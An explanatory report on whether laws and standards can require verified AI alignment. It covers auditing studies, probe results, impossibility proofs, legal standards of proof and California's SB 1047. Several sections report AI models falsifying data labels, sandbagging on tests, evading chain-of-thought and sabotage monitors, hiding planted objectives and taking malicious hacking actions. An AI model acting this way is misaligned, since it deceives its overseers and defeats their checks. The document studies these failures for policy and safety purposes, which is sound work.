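# AI laws and agreements that assume a model's alignment can be verified

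## What it would take to verify a model's alignment, and what tests can show now

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI model pursues the goals its developers intended, including when nobody is watching. To verify a claim is to confirm it without having to take the developer's word for it. Some recent laws, bills, accords and treaty proposals call for a developer, an auditor or a government office to confirm that a model is safe, pursues the intended goals, or hides nothing. Most of them concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. As of October 2026, no test can confirm any of these things for a frontier model. Tests can establish other things, and whether a rule is workable depends on which of them it requires.

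A language model's alignment is hard to verify because developers train its behaviour instead of writing it as rules that a reader could inspect. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs score well, and models with different goals can all score well. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal in its ordinary outputs. Scheming is the narrower case in which a model deceives its developers or overseers to pursue a goal they did not intend. People worry that both could lead to loss of control, a situation in which a model acts outside its developer's or operator's control and nobody can readily correct or stop it.

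### Ways of examining a model

Most testing is behavioural evaluation, in which testers give the model tasks and judge it by its outputs and actions. In red-teaming, the testers act as adversaries and search for failures. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. One of their simpler tools is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) to recognise, for example, a deceptive answer.

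The tests a checker can run depend on how much of the system the checker may examine. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) divides this access into five levels. At the behavioural level, a checker can only send queries and read outputs. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents, such as descriptions of the training data. Grey-box access includes activations or internal logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and white-box access covers the full weights, the training data and the training process. The last level, state-embedded access, is for government bodies with statutory powers of inspection.

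### Four things a rule can require

Legislators can write a requirement for aligned models in at least four ways, which differ greatly in how anyone would check compliance.

| What the rule requires | Example | What would settle compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the model | The model has no hidden objective | Knowledge of what the model would do in every situation, or of the goals its weights encode |
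| Evidence about the model | The developer runs certain tests and reports the results | The test records, and preferably a rerun by an outsider |
| Conduct by the developer | The developer writes a safety plan, follows it and reports incidents | Documents, interviews, inspection |
| A countable quantity | Training used no more than $10^{26}$ operations | Computing records and hardware counts |

Readers easily confuse one row with another. A law that makes a developer publish its test results requires evidence. Describing it as a law against hidden objectives turns it into a requirement that the model have a certain property, and that requirement is far harder to meet. Legal standards of proof separately govern how sure the developer must be.

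### Why a clean record says little about absence

One good example is enough to show that a model has a hidden objective, but no comparable evidence shows that it has none. A model that conceals a goal whenever it recognises a test can produce exactly the same test results as a model that never had the goal. Even without concealment, a finite set of tests supports only a limited claim, whose strength can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

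Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing them all is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. That chance is 0.05 when $p \approx 0.0003$, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A model that handled ten million similar requests a day could therefore fail 3,000 times daily, and this would still be consistent with its test results.

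The bound applies only to prompts similar to those tested, and a change in the instructions can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship, describes a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, run by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 control runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The same arithmetic puts the upper bound for the control prompts at 1.5 in 10,000, well below the rate Apollo observed without the explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a larger difference in simulated hacking exercises. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet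 access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A tester who used only the stricter instructions would have reported a rate about thirty times lower.

A regulator can crash a car at a few speeds and largely infer how it will perform at others. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to causal theory: Newton's second law explains why a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will withstand one at 30. Deep learning has no such law. The paper gives the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the benchmark contains the word "help", the model can pass by reacting to that word, then comply with a dangerous request that doesn't contain it. A random sample of real use does support a bound on the failure rate in further use of the same kind, even without a causal theory, so the paper goes too far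 in concluding that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Its argument does hold for new kinds of use, and for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

If a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, a passed test may barely change that estimate. Say the test passes 95% of models with a hidden objective and 99% of models without one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective and 95 of these pass; 900 have none and 891 pass. Among the 986 that pass, 95 have a hidden objective, or about 9.6%. A failed test would be more informative, because 5 of the 14 failing models have a hidden objective, about 36%. Passing ten tests of the same quality would lower the probability from 10% to 6.9% if the tests' errors were independent, but they would not be independent if one method of concealment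 worked against all ten. For a single passed test to lower the probability to 1%, the test would have to catch 91 of every 100 models with a hidden objective.

### Tests of the testers

Nobody can measure that catch rate on real frontier models, because nobody knows which of them have hidden objectives. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it.

The best-known attempt is a blind auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from its graders in unintended ways, and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu add that the teams with interpretability tools did markedly better than the one denied access to data. The result was encouraging, but it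 concerned one model with one objective, and human teams cannot replay the game once they know the answer.

AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human teams and tests 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, among them a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. They planted each behaviour using four training recipes, all of which also taught the model not to confess. The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue. Interpretability tools helped somewhat on the easier targets, lowered the average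 success rate on models with stronger training against confession, and never matched the best tools that used only the target's outputs. The training recipe mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

If a test caught 58% of hidden objectives and never flagged a clean model, a pass would lower the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 4.5%. If it caught 22.2%, a pass would lower the estimate only to 8%. Even these figures are optimistic in one respect, because the agent was told that there was a planted behaviour to find. Every target had one, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than diffuse goals that emerge in ordinary training. However, Haiku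 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous capability look absent. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five correctly. Its errors were mainly false accusations, as it accused all three benign models and missed one sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which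 Taylor and colleagues describe as worse than chance.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer can therefore remove this kind of underperformance without finding out whether the model had it. Taylor and colleagues caution that training may restore performance more easily in password-locked models than in models that sandbag for reasons of their own, and that ten models (counting a trial game) and one blue team are too few for statistical guarantees.

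Probes look much better in some other work. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a test of whole models performed that well, a pass would cut the 10% to below 1%. But those rates describe single responses in scenarios that researchers built, and in the sandbagging game the red team's double negatives were enough to set off the probes on benign models. A probe may be less accurate against an opponent who has prepared for it, or on a model unlike those it was trained on.

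In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a stress test of a method for training models not to scheme. Seth and Sankarapu conclude from it that closer access makes evaluators better at drawing out bad behaviour. They also point out that in any study of this kind, a model that suppresses a trait throughout the test looks like a model without it, however skilled the questioning.

Since then, chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the more promising sources of evidence, has weakened. Current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and includes less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's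 testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed without being detected and sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In most of these cases, testers had instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI's main defence is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and considerable evidence supports the comparison. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for severe misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra also shows more evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, it voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of those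 rates and a three-day testing window, Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI reports that the gap between the two models persists when it excludes tasks on which either model voiced awareness, but this check cannot detect awareness that a model does not voice.

The trend may continue because of how models are designed. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in steps that no human can read. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's increased control over its chain of thought.

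### What impossibility proofs rule out

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that no general procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, though it can have any two of these properties. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned model, a complete one never rejects an aligned model, over all possible inputs, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size.

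The first of two separate reasons is computational. Proving even simple properties of a neural network over all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of proving that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter. For architectures that can simulate any computer program, the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs.

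The other reason is that queries give limited information, which Agarwal illustrates with a toy model. The model takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is aligned and a model with θ = 0.06 is not, but their answers differ only on inputs between those two thresholds. A tester whose queries all miss that interval cannot tell them apart. Any finite number of queries leaves some gap of this kind, so a tester who never certifies a misaligned model must reject some aligned ones.

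The paper builds on well-established results, but its conclusion is narrower than its title. Agarwal notes that the undecidability result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. The NP-hardness result does apply, but it describes the worst case across a whole class of networks and does not show that alignment is hard to prove for any particular model. The argument from information also assumes that the checker can only submit queries. In the toy example, a checker who could read θ directly would settle the question at once. Nobody currently knows how to read the equivalent of θ from a frontier model's weights, but the theorem about queries does not show that it is impossible.

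Weaker guarantees are still possible. A developer can prove that a property holds over a restricted set of inputs. Agarwal trained a tiny network and obtained a proof covering up to 49% of the region of interest, but the method was inconclusive for the rest. Alternatively, a tester can accept a stated probability of error, as in the example of the 10,000 trials. All current alignment evaluations are of this statistical kind, and they are further limited because testers score models on stand-ins for alignment rather than measuring it directly.

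### The access that checkers have, and what laws are said to demand

Seth and Sankarapu apply these limits to regulation. They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a legal instrument's accepted evidence presupposes and the access that independent checkers can get. They argue that behavioural tests are often adequate for bounded claims, such as whether a model has a given capability or stays within a set limit on bias, but cannot support claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

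They apply the idea to an inventory of 21 instruments, from the EU AI Act to voluntary company frameworks, and colour each by how far an outsider could verify the underlying claims. Sixteen come out amber, meaning that negotiated access could close part of the gap. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is the only one with any green, because it mostly confines itself to claims that behavioural tests can support. Three are red: one group of EU AI Act articles, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and SB 53, the state law that replaced it. (The paper's text speaks of four red rows, but its table has three.)

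The inventory deserves some caution. Both authors work at a company, Lexsi Labs, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. They acknowledge that the coding involves judgement about what access a verifier ought to have. The larger problem is how they infer a law's claims from its words. They list SB 53's explicit duties as a transparency report on catastrophic risk and the reporting of serious incidents within 15 days. They then infer that such a report is meaningful only if the developer can characterise certain properties of the model, and by the end of the entry they describe the "absence of hidden objectives" as something "the statute requires". According to their own table, SB 53 accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, and outside evaluators can largely examine these. They rate SB 53 red because they measure that evidence against the inferred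 claim.

Their diagnosis of behavioural testing is independent of this reading and broadly supported by the auditing studies. But their thesis that governance now demands proof of absence relies on this reading, and can be checked only against the operative words of each law.

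## What the law can ask a developer to show: certification, reasonable assurance, reasonable care, state of the art

Lawmakers usually borrow a standard of proof for AI from a field that has used it for decades: certification from aviation, reasonable assurance from financial auditing, reasonable care from negligence law, or state of the art from European product and data law. These standards work well enough when the technical evidence exists. But in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out that a regulatory goal may be unachievable because the technology it needs does not exist yet. Who bears the consequences then depends largely on which standard the law uses.

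| Standard | Who has to show what | Usual evidence | If nobody can produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The applicant shows a regulator that the product meets the rules | Analysis, tests, records of development | The regulator withholds approval or changes the requirement |
| Reasonable assurance | An independent auditor satisfies itself that a company's statement is materially correct | Records, outside confirmation | The auditor gives no opinion or withdraws |
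| Reasonable care | An injured person shows that the developer took too few precautions | Expert testimony, industry custom, costs and risks | The injured person probably loses |
| State of the art | The company shows that it used current techniques | Technical standards, research, leading practice | The company owes the best available, unless the law is stricter |

### Certification: from failure rates to development process

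To sell a new type of aircraft, a manufacturer must show the regulator that the design meets the safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition, one that would cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a non-binding guidance document, defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less.

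The figure goes back to Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to aircraft systems, which left a budget of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them, which gave $10^{-9}$ for each. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, and the aircraft as a whole may have a rate up to a hundred times higher.

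For hardware, engineers can calculate such a number from the measured failure rates of the parts. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are design mistakes that are present from the start and appear when a particular input triggers them.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to observe failures this rare. A system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, which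 is too few for a reliable estimate. The FAA's figure is per hour and so ten times less demanding, but a single copy would still run for an average of about 114,000 years before it failed.

Butler and Finelli also examined the obvious ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as programmers fix its bugs. When they tried this on one experimental program, the trend implied that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far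 more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that three particular versions are independent enough would take the same impossible amount of testing time. Developers who stack several AI monitors have a similar problem.

In one respect a language model is easier to test than a flight computer, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and much faster than real time. Three billion trials without a failure would support an upper bound of $10^{-9}$ on the probability of failure per trial, at 95% confidence, and a service with ten million requests a day handles that many in ten months. But somebody has to judge whether each answer was correct, a problem that Butler and Finelli also raised. A language model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which flight software cannot do.

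Aviation had by then taken another route. The industry first issued its software guidelines, DO-178, in 1982, and they concern how developers make the software. The FAA explains that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, so an applicant may use "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the 1992 version, DO-178B, which lists 66 objectives, such as reviews, test plans and a documented trail from each requirement to the code and its tests. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet all 66, and progressively less critical software must meet 65, 57 or 28. People independent of the development team must carry out some of the work. The FAA now accepts the successor, DO-178C, under which developers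 should likewise meet every objective for their software's level of criticality.

Rushby calls the result a conundrum because the safety targets are failure rates, but the objectives are all about correctness. It isn't obvious why meeting 66 objectives instead of 65 should make failures a hundred times rarer. One answer from reliability theory is that more evidence of correctness raises the chance that a program has no faults, in which case it will never fail, however long it runs. That gives a reason to value the extra work without measuring its effect. In the slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby described the certifiers' position less kindly: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

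The approach nevertheless has a good record. When Rushby wrote, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He credited sound guidelines and diligent oversight, but also careful accident investigation, a small number of experienced companies, and aircraft designs that change only every 10 or 20 years. Frontier AI has hardly any of these advantages except the small number of companies. The record has also looked worse since two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to data from one faulty sensor, largely as its specification required. An assurance process that checks code against requirements offers little protection when the requirements are wrong.

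That is a serious limitation for alignment, because nobody can write down a full set of requirements for a model's goals or trace a requirement to particular weights. The FAA's roadmap for AI in aircraft distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that continue to learn. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's position that responsibility for meeting requirements lies with the designer and developer, "not the AI itself". This position makes them responsible for supplying the evidence but does not specify how to obtain it.

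Regulators sometimes drop a requirement when applicants have no way to show they meet it. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability targets, because evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios in which an applicant could show compliance. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could similarly certify, for example, that a developer has installed a working shutdown mechanism. The public should not read that certificate as a finding about the model's goals.

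### Reasonable assurance: high but not absolute

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for financial auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1000* (2024) defines reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance that is not absolute, but gives no percentage. An auditor reaches this level by collecting enough relevant and reliable evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to "an appropriately low level".

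Management prepares the accounts and is responsible for them, while an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The auditor may assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and may not settle for evidence that is "less than persuasive". An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

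Financial auditors can give reasonable assurance because accounting has most of what alignment testing lacks. A reporting framework defines what correct accounts look like, and auditors use the concept of materiality to decide which errors are too small to matter. They can also check a company's cash balance with its bank, which has no reason to join in a deception. For a claim that a model has no hidden objective, there is no agreed framework and no independent source comparable to the bank. Even the best tool in AuditBench found planted behaviours in only 58% of runs, and nobody knows how well it would detect goals that arose without being planted. A conscientious auditor asked for reasonable assurance on that claim would probably have to decline to give an opinion.

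The same auditor could give reasonable assurance on narrower claims, such as that a developer ran the tests it described and reported all the results. So a law that uses the term needs to specify the claim and what happens if the auditor disclaims an opinion. If the developer may still release the model, the disclaimer is only a warning, but if it may not, the law in effect bans any model for which auditors can't give assurance on the required claim until the science improves.

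### Reasonable care: the Hand formula and its missing number

Negligence law doesn't require anybody to prove that a product is safe. A person who has suffered harm must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the defendant failed to take the precautions a reasonable person would have taken, and that this failure caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. A defendant owes a precaution when its burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

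$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose an extra audit of a model costs $20 million and would prevent an accident that causes $1 billion in damage. The developer owes the audit if $P$, the probability of the accident without the audit, is above 2%. If one credible expert puts $P$ at 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 million and the audit is a waste. If another puts it at 10%, the expected loss is $100 million and skipping the audit is clearly negligent. When expert estimates range this widely, the formula can't settle the case, and a plaintiff who can't show that the higher estimate is more likely to be right will probably lose.

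The example also assumes that the audit catches every fault that would lead to an accident. A precaution counts only for the harm it would prevent, so if the audit catches 58% of those faults, the threshold rises from 2% to about 3.4%. If it catches 22%, roughly the average success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench, the threshold rises to 9%. This standard therefore makes poor tests harder to require, so a developer may have to do less when its model is hardest to check.

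However, the disagreement matters less as the possible loss grows. If a perfect audit costs $20 million, probability estimates from 0.1% to 10% give different answers about whether it is justified only for losses between $200 million and $20 billion. Above $20 billion, even the lowest estimate justifies the audit. The formula can require expensive precautions against catastrophic harms, but courts normally apply it after the accident, when the developer may be unable to pay.

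Courts also treat custom, meaning what others in the industry do, as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners didn't provide them either. Hand reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a device. Because the radios already existed and were cheap, a plaintiff can use the case against a developer that ignores an effective test, but not when nobody has invented one.

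If an industry has no settled practice, the parties rely heavily on expert witnesses. American federal judges screen such testimony under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and may consider whether others have tested the expert's method, whether it has a known error rate, and whether specialists accept it. An expert who testified that an audit would have exposed a model's hidden objective could cite error rates only for faults that researchers had planted, and the defence would certainly object. Testimony that a developer ignored its own test results would be much harder to challenge.

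The final version of California's SB 1047 replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) predicts that this change will mean less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. Although the term's general meaning is settled, what it requires of a company training a frontier model is unclear, and will probably stay so until courts have decided some cases.

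### State of the art: a standard that moves

European legislators often refer to the state of the art, the level of technical practice that experts currently recognise, instead of naming a technique. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and to be able to demonstrate that they have done so. Encryption that satisfied this rule in 2018 may not satisfy it now, even without an amendment to the text.

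Statutes differ on what happens when current technology cannot meet a safety requirement. Under the EU's Machinery Directive (2006), a manufacturer that cannot fully meet a safety objective, given the state of the art, must design the machine to come as close to it as possible, and may then sell it. German nuclear law is much stricter. German lawyers distinguish the "generally recognised rules of technology", which most practitioners accept, from the "state of technology", which includes advanced methods that the industry has not yet widely adopted. The Atomic Energy Act holds reactors to a third, higher standard, the "state of science and technology". In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar fast-breeder reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that if scientists consider a precaution necessary under this standard and engineers cannot yet build it, the authority may not license the plant.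 The court did accept that citizens must live with some residual risk, since no regulator can exclude every conceivable accident.

The two approaches would give opposite results for frontier models, whose alignment cannot yet be verified. A rule like the Machinery Directive's would let a developer release a model after the best available alignment tests. A rule like Kalkar's would prohibit its release if scientists judged verified alignment to be a necessary precaution.

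Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took every care, but it escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that "knowledge" here means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the producer's industry was unaware of it. The replacement directive, which explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the defence but lets member states restrict it.

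A developer whose model turned out to have a hidden objective might raise the defence, since no test could have found the fault. An English case suggests that it might fail. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had contracted hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The High Court refused the defence because the producers knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they could not then screen for it. Researchers have written about hidden objectives for years, so a developer could hardly claim that the risk was unknown. The decision doesn't bind EU courts, and a claimant would still have to persuade a court that the model was defective. But on this reading the developer would be liable for a fault it could not have detected, whereas it would probably not be liable in negligence.

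Supporters of a moving standard can argue that AI testing changes quickly. If a 2025 statute had required chain-of-thought monitoring, developers would now be bound to a method that GPT-6 Astra has already made less dependable. Aviation took 20 years to replace DO-178B with DO-178C, and AI legislation updated that slowly could not keep up with changes in testing. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models uses the phrase "state of the art" for much the same reason.

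Critics worry that companies' weak testing practices will set the standard for compliance. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they control most of the access that researchers need to develop better tests. If all of them rely on behavioural evaluation, they can easily present it as the state of the art. A company that finds a better but expensive test also raises its own legal duties, so it has less reason to look for one.

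The stricter German and EU readings partly answer this, because an outside laboratory can raise the standard by demonstrating a better method, even if the industry doesn't adopt it. This works only if someone other than the developers decides what counts as state of the art and outsiders have enough access to do the research. Even then, the standard can rise only as far as the best existing method. If that method misses most hidden objectives, a developer can still comply fully by using it, unless the law also forbids release when the best method is inadequate.

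## California's SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

California's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. Opponents described SB 1047 as a bill that would make developers prove their models safe. Legislators rewrote its central test several times, but no version required a developer to show what goals a model had.

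### From a compulsory determination to an optional exemption

SB 1047 began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and others of similar ability. Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

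A hazardous capability was one that people could use to cause certain disasters much more easily than without such a model. These disasters included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. The determination concerned what a model could do, regardless of its goals, and testers can measure capabilities much better than goals. The definition also counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. This was sensible, because when researchers later built models to underperform on tests, a little training restored their full performance.

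Nobody can test a model before training it, so the bill let a developer make the determination beforehand if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had a determination. Because the new model had to score lower than an existing one, a developer that wanted to train the most capable model in the world could not use this comparison.

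A developer that couldn't make the determination before training could still train the model, but it had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and follow a written safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test whether it could now make the determination. If it still couldn't, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless there remained "an unreasonable risk that an individual may be able to use the hazardous capabilities" to cause one of the listed harms. The equivalent rule for starting training also covered the risk that "the covered model itself" would use them. The release rule mentioned only individuals, so the February text barred release over the risk that people would misuse a model, but not over what the model might do on its own.

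A developer that made the determination had to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings points out that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. By March the bill also covered good-faith errors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A developer that made one remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

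Under the bill, a developer could not rely on a determination that ignored a reasonably foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. If this text were law today, for example, OpenAI would have to account for sandbagging because Anthropic has helped publish research on it. The bill could thus keep the required testing up to date without naming any particular test.

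Wiener made the determination optional in the text of 16 April, by then titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). It replaced "shall" with "may" and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption", but kept the same test. A developer could now choose not to certify anything about its model's capabilities and accept the full set of duties. The Senate passed the bill with this exemption on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

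### Reasonable assurance and the Caltech objection

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sets out amendments that removed the exemption and limited the bill to models costing more than $100 million to train. Under them, every covered developer needed a protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm", and it could not release a model if such a risk existed.

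The February text already used the term "reasonable assurance." It required a developer without a determination to have a protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that its models would have no hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. In the June version, the assurance concerned risk rather than capability, and the risk now included harm that the model itself might cause after release.

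A developer could meet the new test by showing either that the model was incapable of causing a critical harm or that a capable model was unlikely to cause one. The second claim is about behaviour, including in situations that nobody has tested, and a hidden objective could make it false. SB 1047 came closest to requiring verified alignment here, although its text still referred to a risk of harm, not to the model's goals. The second claim matters more as models improve, because developers can rely less on showing that a model is incapable.

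Researchers at Caltech wrote a letter opposing the bill, arguing that the confidence it required was "virtually impossible" to achieve. Brookings replies that the researchers misread the standard. When they published the letter, the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings agrees that no developer could guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model, but the bill didn't require this. Brookings suspects that the misreading helped get the standard removed.

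Brookings is right about the wording, but the disclaimer doesn't establish that anybody could reach even the lower level of confidence. Brookings concedes that drawing out everything a frontier model can do is quite difficult, and that the best practices for doing so are still developing. After fine-tuning and red-teaming, a developer could probably have given reasonable assurance about a model that plainly lacked a dangerous capability. The evidence would have been much weaker for a model that had the capability and was safe only if it had no hidden objective, and the AuditBench results suggest that it still is. The Caltech researchers overstated what the bill demanded, but they had a point about how little the available tests could show.

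Companies made a related complaint. In a letter to legislators quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". Supporters could answer that, under the bill, developers would write their own protocols and decide most of the details themselves.

Other scientists supported the bill. In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, signed a letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig that called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. They stressed how little it demanded, since it created no licensing system and relied on companies to assess their own risks. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill because she said developers would have to predict every possible use of their models. The two sides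 disagreed about the size of the risk and about how much the bill required of developers.

### Anthropic's letters and the change to reasonable care

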